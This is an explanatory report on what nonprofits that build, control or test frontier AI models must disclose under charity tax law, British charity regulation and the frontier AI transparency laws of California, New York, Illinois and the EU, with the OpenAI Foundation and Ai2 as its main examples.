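# Disclosure and reporting duties for nonprofit organisations doing frontier AI work

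## Which nonprofits work on frontier AI, and why is their disclosure a question of its own?

Disclosure and reporting duties are legal obligations to tell the public or an authority what an organisation does and how it is run. Nonprofits that build, control or test advanced artificial intelligence can be subject to two sets of these duties. Charity law requires accounts of money and governance, and newer AI laws require the developers of the largest models to publish how they handle severe risks. Legislators wrote neither set with a charity that builds such models in mind. One charity in this position, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company behind ChatGPT and reported assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest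 US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### Charities, companies and the frontier

The shareholders of an ordinary company own it, elect its directors, may take its profit, and can sell their shares if they dislike what they learn about it. A nonprofit has no such owners. It may earn more than it spends, but nobody may take the surplus as profit. A charity is a nonprofit that must also serve a public purpose, such as education or scientific research, so a golf club can be a nonprofit without being a charity. In the United States, charities can usually be identified by their tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code.

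A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Shareholders own it, it pays ordinary taxes, and it differs from other companies mainly in that its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' interests. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing for The Conversation in February 2026, pointed out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. The same article describes an annual benefit report to shareholders and the public, but Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's PBC, requires only a statement to stockholders at least once every two years and generally doesn't require the company to publish it.

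A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mostly use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that also exceed a revenue threshold. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

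### Who trains, who controls, who tests

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the clearest example of a charity that trains general-purpose models itself. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Seattle institute in 2014, according to Ai2's *About us*, and a press release from AI2 (2023) confirms its 501(c)(3) status. Its models are a long way from the frontier. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The research agent in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published a day later, has 4 billion.

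These models fall far below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6ND operations. To reach 10²⁶ with the largest Olmicro model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, Ai2 would need 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2.7 billion) tokens, or about six quadrillion. That is about 400 times the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta reported for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

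Ai2 made Olmicro small on purpose, for researchers who study how models learn, and has trained larger models. Better evidence of Ai2's limits comes from its board chair, Bill Hilf. When chief executive Ali Farhadi resigned in March 2026, Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board has to weigh whether philanthropic money is best spent trying to keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Farhadi wanted to work at that scale. Microsoft was soon hiring him, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and other senior researchers, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

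Other nonprofits train models for narrower purposes. EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community, made Pythia, the 2023 suite of language models that Ai2 wants to bring up to date with Olmicro. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design. Arc Institute, a biology institute in California, built the Evo models, which work on DNA sequences and so don't count as "general-purpose", however capable they become. None of these organisations is near the frontier today, and the strongest general-purpose models come from companies.

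One of those companies, OpenAI, has a charity above it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money its models required. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2024. Investors' returns were capped at 100 times their stake, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. In late 2024 investors supplied another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional structure with shares and no caps. OpenAI completed that change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a PBC. The Foundation took a 26% stake, which *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor,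 2025) valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone holds special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group, a PBC, and to replace them at any time. The Lenfest Institute, another nonprofit, also controls a PBC, the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. The scholar in The Conversation overlooks these appointment rights and confuses ownership with control in reading the Foundation's 26% stake as a surrender of nearly three-quarters of its control. The scholar's other objection is harder to answer. At the reorganisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so largely the same people ran the company and oversaw it. OpenAI said that a second director would leave the Group's board within a year and stay on only as a non-voting observer.

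OpenAI Group is therefore a frontier developer, but the charity that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, is not itself one. The foundation's website lists programmes in life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, and does not mention model training among them.

Some nonprofits test or measure frontier models but neither train them nor control anyone who does. METR runs experiments on how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete unaided, and Epoch AI tracks the computation, cost and capability of leading models. Such groups belong in this discussion because a tester sometimes works with a model before its release, on terms agreed with the developer, and may then know things about the model that the public does not.

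### To whom a charity answers

Taxpayers subsidise charities. In the United States, a charity pays no federal income tax on what it earns in pursuing its purpose, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The benefit grows with the charity's wealth. A charity in the OpenAI Foundation's position generally owes no tax on gains from selling shares, whereas a taxable company would. In return for the subsidy, the directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose and, through it, to the public.

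The public has few ways to hold them to it. A shareholder who suspects a company's directors of neglect can ask to inspect its records and, in many cases, sue, but someone who suspects the same of a charity usually lacks standing, the right to bring that claim before a court. Instead, the state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf, and has a great many to watch. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued to undo its conversion. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Because the case was dismissed over timing, it settles little about what other donors could do.

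Published information matters more where so few people can sue. An attorney general, a journalist or a donor can act only on what they know, and much of that now comes from Form 990, the annual return that most charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and must let anyone read. The scholar in The Conversation used it to find a change in OpenAI's stated mission. In the 2022 and 2023 returns, the mission referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity"; the 2024 return left out both "safely" and the phrase about being free of any need to generate financial return. The scholar concludes that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. One line of a tax form is limited evidence for that, since the new wording is close to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter and the company still writes about safety elsewhere. Form 990 is also a late and incomplete source. The 2024 return became public in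 November 2025, more than ten months after the end of the year it covered, and the form has no place to report what a model can do or which dangers the board considered.

Securities law may soon fill part of the gap for OpenAI Group. In June 2026 the company filed confidential paperwork for a possible public sale of shares. O'Brien noted that it had not disclosed how much money it was making at the time. A listing would bring regular published accounts, but these serve people deciding whether to buy or sell shares, who have little reason to ask whether the Foundation should have held back a profitable model. That may be the most important thing for the public to know, since the charity exists to benefit them.

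### What fuller disclosure would contain

Proposals for fuller disclosure concern capabilities, risk assessments and ties to for-profit partners. Information on capabilities would cover what the models an organisation builds or controls can do, including unwanted abilities such as helping someone break into a computer network. A risk assessment is the developer's documented judgement of what severe harm a model could cause and whether the safeguards are sufficient. SB 53 already requires something close to this from large frontier developers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they must publish a framework that sets out the thresholds at which a capability counts as a potential catastrophic risk, the measures they take in response, and how they consider both when deciding whether to release or use a model.

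A nonprofit's ties to for-profit partners matter most for disclosure, and they vary widely in size. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open-source tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, is backing a $152 million programme at Ai2 together with the US National Science Foundation. Nothing suggests that either arrangement is improper, but an outsider would still want to know who owns the results and whether the partner has any say over what Ai2 publishes.

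Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is tied to OpenAI Group. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, according to the tax filing that the New York Times obtained, it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. A committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards or stop the release of a model. Stopping an important release may well lower the value of the Foundation's own assets. The directors might still make the right decision, but the public cannot judge that without seeing both the risk assessment and the financial interest.

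None of the main AI laws imposes all of these disclosure duties on nonprofits specifically. SB 53 covers developers based on how much computation they use, and their revenue determines how much they must do. The law firm ZwillGen notes that some duties apply to all frontier developers and others only to large ones. Charitable status adds no duties. New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, a bill that the Illinois legislature passed, also apply to frontier developers, and SB 315 would add yearly audits by independent third parties. The law firm Akerman compares both with SB 53. A federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would require large AI developers to publish information about their models, according to Alston & Bird. Some states may have narrower measures aimed at nonprofits, but these are the laws and bills that have shaped the field.

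Lawmakers knowingly left out smaller developers. In its findings for a bill on frontier models, the Illinois General Assembly wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need their own legislation. Ai2's current models are in this group, so Ai2 must account for its money as a charity but can choose how much to disclose about its models. It discloses a great deal, and released Olmicro with its code, training logs and evaluation results. At OpenAI, AI law applies to the Group as a developer and charity law applies to the Foundation as a charity, but both largely leave out how the Foundation uses its power over the Group. The closest thing to a rule on this is the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection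 alongside it. Both documents apply only to OpenAI.

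## What do charities already have to publish?

Outside those two agreements, the OpenAI Foundation has much the same publication duties as a museum or a food bank. The most important disclosure is Form 990. A charity must complete the full form if it takes in at least $200,000 a year or holds at least $500,000 in assets. Smaller charities can file shorter versions, and churches don't have to file. The core form is 12 pages long, followed by schedules for particular activities, such as Schedule H for hospitals. An officer signs the whole return under penalty of perjury.

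### Reading a return

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows how the parts work when a small charity controls a very large company.

In Part III of Form 990, a charity states its mission and describes what it accomplished in the three programmes it spent the most on. OpenAI reported one programme, which cost $7.67 million, nearly all of it in grants to other organisations. Its models cost far more, but its for-profit subsidiaries paid for them, so the models did not count among the charity's largest programmes. OpenAI described a few of them anyway, as "additional milestones" that it owed to its control of the subsidiaries. It wrote that it had shared early progress on Sora, a model that generates video, and had let experts in misinformation, hateful content and bias test it. It described o1-mini, a reasoning model, as faster, cheaper and particularly good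 at coding. It also reported forming the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and adopting its recommendations in five areas, which the committee had spent 90 days developing.

A reader cannot learn from this what Sora's testers found, whether o1-mini could help someone do serious harm, or what the committee recommended beyond the names of the five areas. OpenAI published some of that elsewhere, but Form 990 did not require it to.

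The information on grants is much more precise. OpenAI listed 22 grants, with each recipient's address, the amount and the purpose. Fourteen of them, worth $4.9 million or about 65% of the total, were for "superalignment", OpenAI's name for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley each received $950,000, and EleutherAI received $250,000. The smallest grant was $50,000, to Recidiviz, a nonprofit that works on criminal justice data. OpenAI also listed $15,250 in bank fees.

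Part VI covers governance, mostly through yes-or-no questions. Charities must disclose how many independent directors they have and whether they have policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and the destruction of documents, though the tax code does not require such policies. OpenAI reported nine voting directors, eight of them independent, and had all three policies. The nearest thing to an incident report is a line where charities disclose whether they discovered a "significant diversion" of their assets during the year, such as theft by an employee. OpenAI answered no. The form has no similar line for a product that injured someone or nearly did.

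In Part VII, a charity must list what its directors and senior staff earned, both from the charity and from related organisations. OpenAI's charity had one employee in 2024 and paid $12,933 in salary, to its secretary and treasurer. Related organisations paid the people on the list a total of about $1.55 million. Six of the outside directors received between $127,500 and about $144,000 each, all from related organisations, although OpenAI recorded their work as five hours a week for the charity and none for those organisations. Directors paid this way can still count as independent under the form's definition, which allows reasonable fees for serving on a board. Even so, the payments are relevant to judging how closely the board oversaw the companies that made them.

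Three people on the list also held profits interests (rights to share in future gains) in a related organisation. Filers are supposed to name these people, but OpenAI gave only the number.

Accounting rules make the balance sheet the most misleading part of this return. OpenAI reported total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024, nearly all of it cash, and nothing on the lines for investments. Investors had recently valued the company the charity controlled at $157 billion, as reported in AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The charity also had a right to all of that company's profit above the caps. But a public charity generally reports assets at their book value, which can be close to zero for a claim that cost it little and has not yet paid out.

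OpenAI's charity would have had to disclose more if it had been a private foundation, the kind of charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. Private foundations must report the market value of their assets as well as the book value, on a separate return called Form 990-PF. OpenAI doesn't file that form because it counts as a public charity. The usual test is whether at least a third of a charity's income over five years counts as public support. OpenAI calculated that 86.75% of about $8.9 million did. The calculation did not include the value of the company it controlled. After the reorganisation, some commentators suspected that the Foundation had become a private foundation, but the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it is still a public charity. She is also concerned about some of the rules for both kinds of charity.

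Schedule O, where charities explain their answers in words, is also worth reading. The explanations sometimes fit poorly with the boxes ticked elsewhere. In Part VI, OpenAI answered yes to whether it had followed a written policy for evaluating its joint ventures with taxable companies. In Schedule O, it wrote that it had no written joint venture policy for its for-profit subsidiaries but had taken "extensive steps" to protect its tax exemption, such as keeping control of them. On changes to its governing documents, it wrote only that it had taken the name OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025. That was the day of the reorganisation, three weeks before it signed the return. Because the return covered 2024, OpenAI did not have to explain the reorganisation there, but a reader in November 2025 would hardly have guessed from the return that it had happened.

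Schedule O can also show changes in a charity's procedures. In an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its accounting team, its secretary and an outside preparer reviewed the return before the secretary presented it to the board or someone the board had chosen. By the 2024 return, an audit committee made up only of independent directors had to approve the filing. OpenAI wrote "No documents available to the public except as required by law" when describing public access to its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements.

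### When the public finds out

A charity's return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after its financial year ends, which is 15 May for a charity that uses the calendar year. Any charity can get six more months by filing a short form, without giving a reason, which moves the 15 May deadline to 15 November. In 2025 that was a Saturday, so the deadline moved to Monday 17 November, the day Altman signed OpenAI's return for 2024. This timing was proper, and large charities often use the whole extension.

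With the extension, the public learns of an event in late December about ten and a half months later, and of one in early January more than 22 months later. OpenAI formed a committee in May 2024 and described it in its tax return a year and a half later. Promises can take even longer to check. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Some of that money may go out in early 2027, and the Foundation can file its return for 2027 as late as November 2028. Someone who relied on Form 990 alone might therefore wait more than two and a half years to find out whether the Foundation kept its pledge. The Foundation could publish the figures sooner.

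Anyone can ask a charity for copies of the returns it has filed for the latest three years, without giving a reason. The charity must provide them on the spot to someone who asks in person, and within 30 days to someone who writes. It can charge a reasonable fee for copying, or post the returns online instead of answering individual requests. Most people never need to ask, because the news organisation ProPublica keeps a free database of nonprofit returns. Its *Openai Inc* page covers the returns from 2016 to 2024. The names of a public charity's donors, which go on Schedule B, stay confidential.

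The same right of access covers a charity's application to the IRS for tax exemption. AP found that OpenAI, in its 2016 application, had told the IRS it did not plan any joint ventures with for-profit organisations, or any role in developing commercial products. It later did both. A spokesperson told AP that the mission had remained constant. The application is a good record of what a charity's founders intended, but the charity does not update it when plans change. It reports new activities on later returns, so a reader has to compare the documents to see how much its plans have changed.

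### California's registry

States add their own requirements. A charity that holds assets or raises money in California must generally register with the Registry of Charities and Fundraisers, which the attorney general runs. Each year the charity renews its registration and attaches its Form 990. The renewal form has further questions on matters such as theft, dealings with directors and government funding. The public can look up the filings online. The California version of OpenAI's 2020 return is the federal form with a state registration number at the top. For 2024, OpenAI listed California and Delaware as the states that required a copy of its return.

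California also requires charities with revenue of $2 million or more to have an independent accountant audit their financial statements, which the IRS does not require of most charities. They must make the audited statements public within nine months of the end of their financial year, sooner than many charities file Form 990. The threshold depends on the charity's own revenue, however large the company it controls. OpenAI's charity had revenue of $691,271 in 2024, so it fell below the threshold, and it reported neither an audit of its own nor inclusion in a consolidated one. The Foundation probably crossed the threshold in 2025, since it began that year with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants. Its audited statements may then be a better source than Form 990 for how it values its shares. They won't cover the models either, except perhaps where a lawsuit or an accident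 threatens the value of the assets.

### OpenAI's returns over time

OpenAI's charity reported expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News. Its expenses fell because the laboratory's main work had moved to the new for-profit subsidiary. Until then, the public could follow the laboratory's spending through the charity's annual Form 990. Afterwards, the form covered a small grant-making charity, and the laboratory's accounts belonged to private companies that did not have to publish them.

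OpenAI's later returns disclosed little of its finances. The charity received $1,611 in contributions in 2022, about $5 million in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024. In 2024 it paid out $7.6 million in grants, mostly from cash it already had. That year, investors put $6.6 billion into the company it controlled. Someone who read only the charity's return could not tell how large the whole enterprise was, even if every figure in it was correct.

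The mission statement has had more attention than the money. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the wording from every return between 2016 and 2024 and used a programmer's tool for comparing versions of a file to show each edit. The main changes since 2020 are these:

| Return for | Stated aim | Words about safety | Free of any need for financial return? |
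|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same, but AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "safely" added; "safe AI technology" kept | Yes |
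| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | Not mentioned |

According to Willison, adding "safely" was the only significant change in 2022, and OpenAI left the wording alone in 2023. The word therefore appeared in only two returns and did not date from OpenAI's founding. OpenAI removed it in 2024, but the larger change that year was the removal of nearly everything else, including a separate passage in the earlier versions that committed OpenAI to safe technology.

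The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim drew attention to the missing word in an article in The Conversation. In the version on The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* page, he observes that nonprofits have come to use these forms to signal their missions to the world because the IRS makes them public. In Fortune (2026), he argued that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the Group accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

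His worry is reasonable, but the rest of the return weakens the evidence for it. A few lines below the new mission, in the account of its programmes, OpenAI said it formed the Safety and Security Committee because of "the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". This is the old mission almost word for word, so the idea is still in the return, though no longer in the mission line.

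A charity's binding purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and it can't change that purpose by editing the mission line on its Form 990. That line should give the mission its board has adopted. Willison notes that the IRS can still use it to judge whether the charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. A change to the line is a good reason to check the certificate and ask the board what it decided.

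The Foundation's return for 2025 shows far larger assets than its earlier returns. The New York Times reported on it on 1 December 2026, eleven months after the end of the year it covers. According to figures Slashdot quotes from the Times, the Foundation's assets grew roughly 12,000-fold in 2025, from about $14 million to about $167 billion. This growth came from a reorganisation in October 2025, not from ordinary earnings or fundraising. The Foundation exchanged a claim on future profits, which had not appeared among its investments, for shares, whose price can be estimated. Much of this wealth probably existed in 2024 too, but the balance sheet did not capture it.

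The filing revealed that the 26% stake OpenAI announced in October 2025 did not include the Foundation's rights to further shares, which make up about 16% of the total. It also showed that the Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, over five times what it granted in 2024 but only about 0.02% of its year-end assets. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of this size. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had held the shares for just two months and could not easily have sold them.

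The Foundation could have completed every line of its return correctly without disclosing whether the Safety and Security Committee considered delaying a model in 2025 or allowed a release after a disagreement.

Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, made a similar point to WTOP News before the 2025 figures came out. He cautioned that the tax forms are not well suited to capturing OpenAI's activities or how far they serve its charitable mission. People tend to look at the finances, he said, but an equally important question is "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned". He is right about the form. It works fairly well for a charity that runs a shelter, because its spending is a fair guide to its work. But the OpenAI Foundation's effect on the world depends far more on the models its company releases than on its grants.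 The Foundation could describe those models and their risks at any length in Part III, but it is not required to.

### The Treasury's plan to revise the form

On 23 April 2026 the US Treasury announced a plan to revise Form 990. The announced subjects include government grants and contracts, and fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages money for a project without its own tax exemption. The announcement does not list AI as a subject. It is unclear whether the Treasury has since proposed regulations to carry out the plan. Charities will keep using the current form until the Treasury adopts changes.

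The plan could still affect nonprofits that work on AI. Charities currently report their government grants as a single total, so a reader of Ai2's return can't tell from that line which agency paid for what. More detail would help with programmes like the one the National Science Foundation and Nvidia are funding there. Young research groups often operate as projects of an existing charity, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. Epoch AI, for instance, spent its first years as a project of Rethink Priorities. The sponsor's return combines the project's finances with the rest of the sponsor's, and outsiders may struggle to separate them.

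Asking charities about their models would be a bigger step. Congress has given the Treasury broad power to decide what goes on the form, but only to carry out the tax laws. A question about who paid for a project easily fits that purpose, but the Treasury would find it harder to explain why tax officials need to know whether a model can help someone attack a computer network. It might argue that they can't otherwise tell whether a charity that builds models is serving its charitable purpose. The announced plan doesn't suggest that the Treasury intends to make that argument.

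### What British charities report in confidence

Charities in England and Wales publish much the same information as American ones. Those with more than a modest income must send their accounts and a trustees' report to the regulator, the Charity Commission, within ten months of the end of their financial year. The Commission puts these on a public register.

Unlike the IRS, the Commission also expects charities to report serious incidents promptly. Its guidance defines a serious incident as an adverse event, actual or alleged, that causes or risks significant harm to people who come into contact with the charity through its work. Significant loss of money, damage to property, and harm to the charity's work or reputation also count. The trustees report what happened and what they are doing about it. Charities with an income above £25,000 must also confirm in their annual return that they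 have no unreported serious incidents. Knowingly or recklessly giving the Commission false or misleading information is an offence.

A British charity that built AI models would therefore have to consider reporting events that an American one could leave off Form 990. The definition includes incidents that only risked significant harm, so some near misses would count. The guidance also covers incidents at a charity's partners, including a trading company it owns, if they seriously affect the charity. A British equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation would probably have to tell the Commission if its company's model contributed to a death, since the damage to the charity's reputation alone could be severe. It is less clear what the trustees should do if their own testers found a dangerous capability that nobody had yet misused. The Commission wrote its guidance mainly with abuse, fraud and accidents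 in mind, and leaves trustees to judge what is significant.

The Commission does not publish these reports. People can request them under freedom of information law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would damage its work or reveal personal information. Trustees may be franker because the reports are not published. The regulator can also hear of a problem within days, whereas the annual accounts might not appear for another year. But people outside the charity usually learn of an incident only if the Commission announces an inquiry or the press finds out.

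## Which AI transparency laws reach a nonprofit?

Charitable status doesn't exempt an organisation from any of the main AI transparency laws, which apply based on the size of its models and, in the American states, its revenue. The three American laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (now enacted). The fourth law is the European Union's AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models. New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California, so the three state laws differ mainly in their exemptions and dates.

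| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | A person who trains, or starts training, a frontier model | Same | Same | A person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market |
| Computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | More than 10²³ as a guide; heavier duties above 10²⁵ |
| Revenue that triggers heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same | None |
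| Do affiliates' revenues count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant |
| Exemption for universities or research | None | Academic research at accredited New York colleges; the Empire AI consortium | None | Models made solely for scientific research |
| Exemption for open-source models | None | None | None | From some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties a year later | 2 August 2025 |

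### Who counts as a developer

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) imposes duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. SB 53 doesn't define "person", but statutes ordinarily use the word to include corporations, and most American charities are corporations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, are clearer. Both define "person" with a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which includes charities. That wording suggests that both laws might exclude state universities, which are part of government. No court has ruled on this because neither law is in force yet.

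Fine-tuning and other major changes the developer makes after the first training run count toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer can cross it after the model first works. The model must also be general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. This probably excludes Arc Institute's DNA models, even though biological weapons are among the dangers the laws are meant to address.

The laws are less clear about nonprofits that modify other people's models instead of training their own, as many do. Suppose a charity downloads a company's open model that took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and trains it for a few more days. The modified model is over the threshold because the original training counts towards the total. In California and New York, the charity probably isn't a frontier developer, since the definition there also requires that the person "has used, or intends to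 use" that much computing power. The Illinois definition lacks those words, so the charity's status there is less certain.

METR and other groups that only test models have no duties under these laws, because they don't train the models. Giving a model to a tester doesn't count as deploying it, so it doesn't oblige the developer to publish anything.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so an organisation can't avoid them by having its office elsewhere. The law firm also reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, a nonprofit is more likely to develop one of these models, though the forecast doesn't separate nonprofits from companies,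 and companies may well build them all.

### Why revenue is a poor test for a charity

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments.

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists basic transparency reports and incident reports as duties of frontier developers generally, and registration and frameworks as duties of large ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report on the state's new registration portal, follows the statute less closely and describes the law as applying to companies above the revenue threshold. A small charity that relied on that description would wrongly conclude that it had no duties.

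California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a fairly good sign of whether a company is small, but a poor sign of whether it is behind the frontier, because a start-up can spend billions of dollars from investors, which don't count as revenue, before it sells anything. Most start-ups that survive will eventually earn too much to qualify for the exemption, but a charity that gives its models away may never earn that much.

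A hypothetical charity has $80 million in annual revenue, all from gifts and grants. A cloud company gives it free use of computers but has no say in how the charity is run. The charity trains a general-purpose model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and puts it online for anyone in the world to download.

The donated computing would be worth far more than the charity's revenue. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The charity would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) chip-seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $170 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips would do the work more cheaply, but the charity would still have used more computing than most organisations could afford.

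None of the three laws defines "gross revenues", so it isn't clear whether the donated computing counts. Form 990 leaves out the free use of equipment and facilities, so the invented charity would report $80 million there. Audited accounts generally include such gifts at their market value, which would bring the total to about $250 million. Both figures are below $500 million, but the choice between them would matter if the computing were worth more than $420 million, or if the charity's ordinary gifts and grants were much larger. A charity could also argue that "gross revenues" means money from sales and excludes donations, although charities normally report donations as revenue.

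According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. The invented charity's computing would exceed both figures at market prices, but it was donated, so the Act would have covered the charity only if the state counted donated computing as a cost. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that on 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that adopted California's revenue test instead. The change made it easier for companies to comply with both laws, but it removed the test that came closer to measuring what a developer can build.

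### What the affiliate rule does

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The rule prevents a group from keeping its sales in one organisation and its training in another so that the developer looks small. It doesn't give the affiliates any duties of their own.

The OpenAI Foundation isn't a frontier developer, because OpenAI Group trains the models. The Paypers names OpenAI among the large developers that must register in New York by 1 January 2027. The Foundation controls the Group and is therefore its affiliate. Its revenue counts towards the Group's total, which hardly matters because the Group is already far above the threshold. The Foundation would have its own duties only if it trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one. Appointing directors to the Group's board probably doesn't count as initiating training,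 because those directors act for the Group when they approve its projects.

If the Foundation began to train frontier models itself, the affiliate rule would make it a large frontier developer from the start, whatever its own revenue, because the Group's revenue would also count. The same would be true of any charity that controls a company with high enough revenue.

How the rule applies to the hypothetical charity depends on its relationship with the cloud company. If the company could choose most of the charity's directors, it would be an affiliate, and the company's revenue would almost certainly make the charity large. None of the state laws defines control, but choosing most of a board would surely count. Supplying computers that the charity can't work without probably wouldn't, even though the company could end the charity's main project by withdrawing them.

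### Universities and open models

A university laboratory usually isn't a separate legal person. If it trained a frontier model, the university would be the developer, and all of the university's revenue would count, including tuition fees and perhaps hospital income. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so one of its laboratories could have the full duties of a large developer in California, while the invented charity, with a bigger budget than most laboratories, would not. No university is known to have trained a model of this size.

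New York is the only one of the three states with an exemption for universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has no equivalent. The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also covers Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions with a shared computing centre. Columbia University could therefore train a frontier model for research without reporting to the state, but it might lose the exemption for a model it ran as a commercial service. Stanford couldn't use the exemption if it released a frontier model in New York, because it is based in another state. Ai2 couldn't use it either, because it does academic research but isn't a college.

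The California, New York and Illinois laws all require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to others to use, modify or copy. All three exclude sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. Illinois also excludes sharing it with researchers of any kind mainly for research on the model. A charity could give its model to a few universities for that purpose without having to publish a report under Illinois law, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

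None of the states exempts open-source models. Putting a model online for anyone to download clearly counts as deployment, since people can then use, modify and copy it. This matters for nonprofits, which often publish their models in full. A downloadable model doesn't come with an account of the dangers its developer considered, though a nonprofit might reasonably feel that publishing the model was already transparent. The developer also can't easily withdraw it if someone discovers a danger later.

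### The European rules

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold. They apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, whether it is a company, charity, university or public authority, and whether or not it charges for the model. Uploading a model to a public website from which Europeans can download it can count as placing it on the market.

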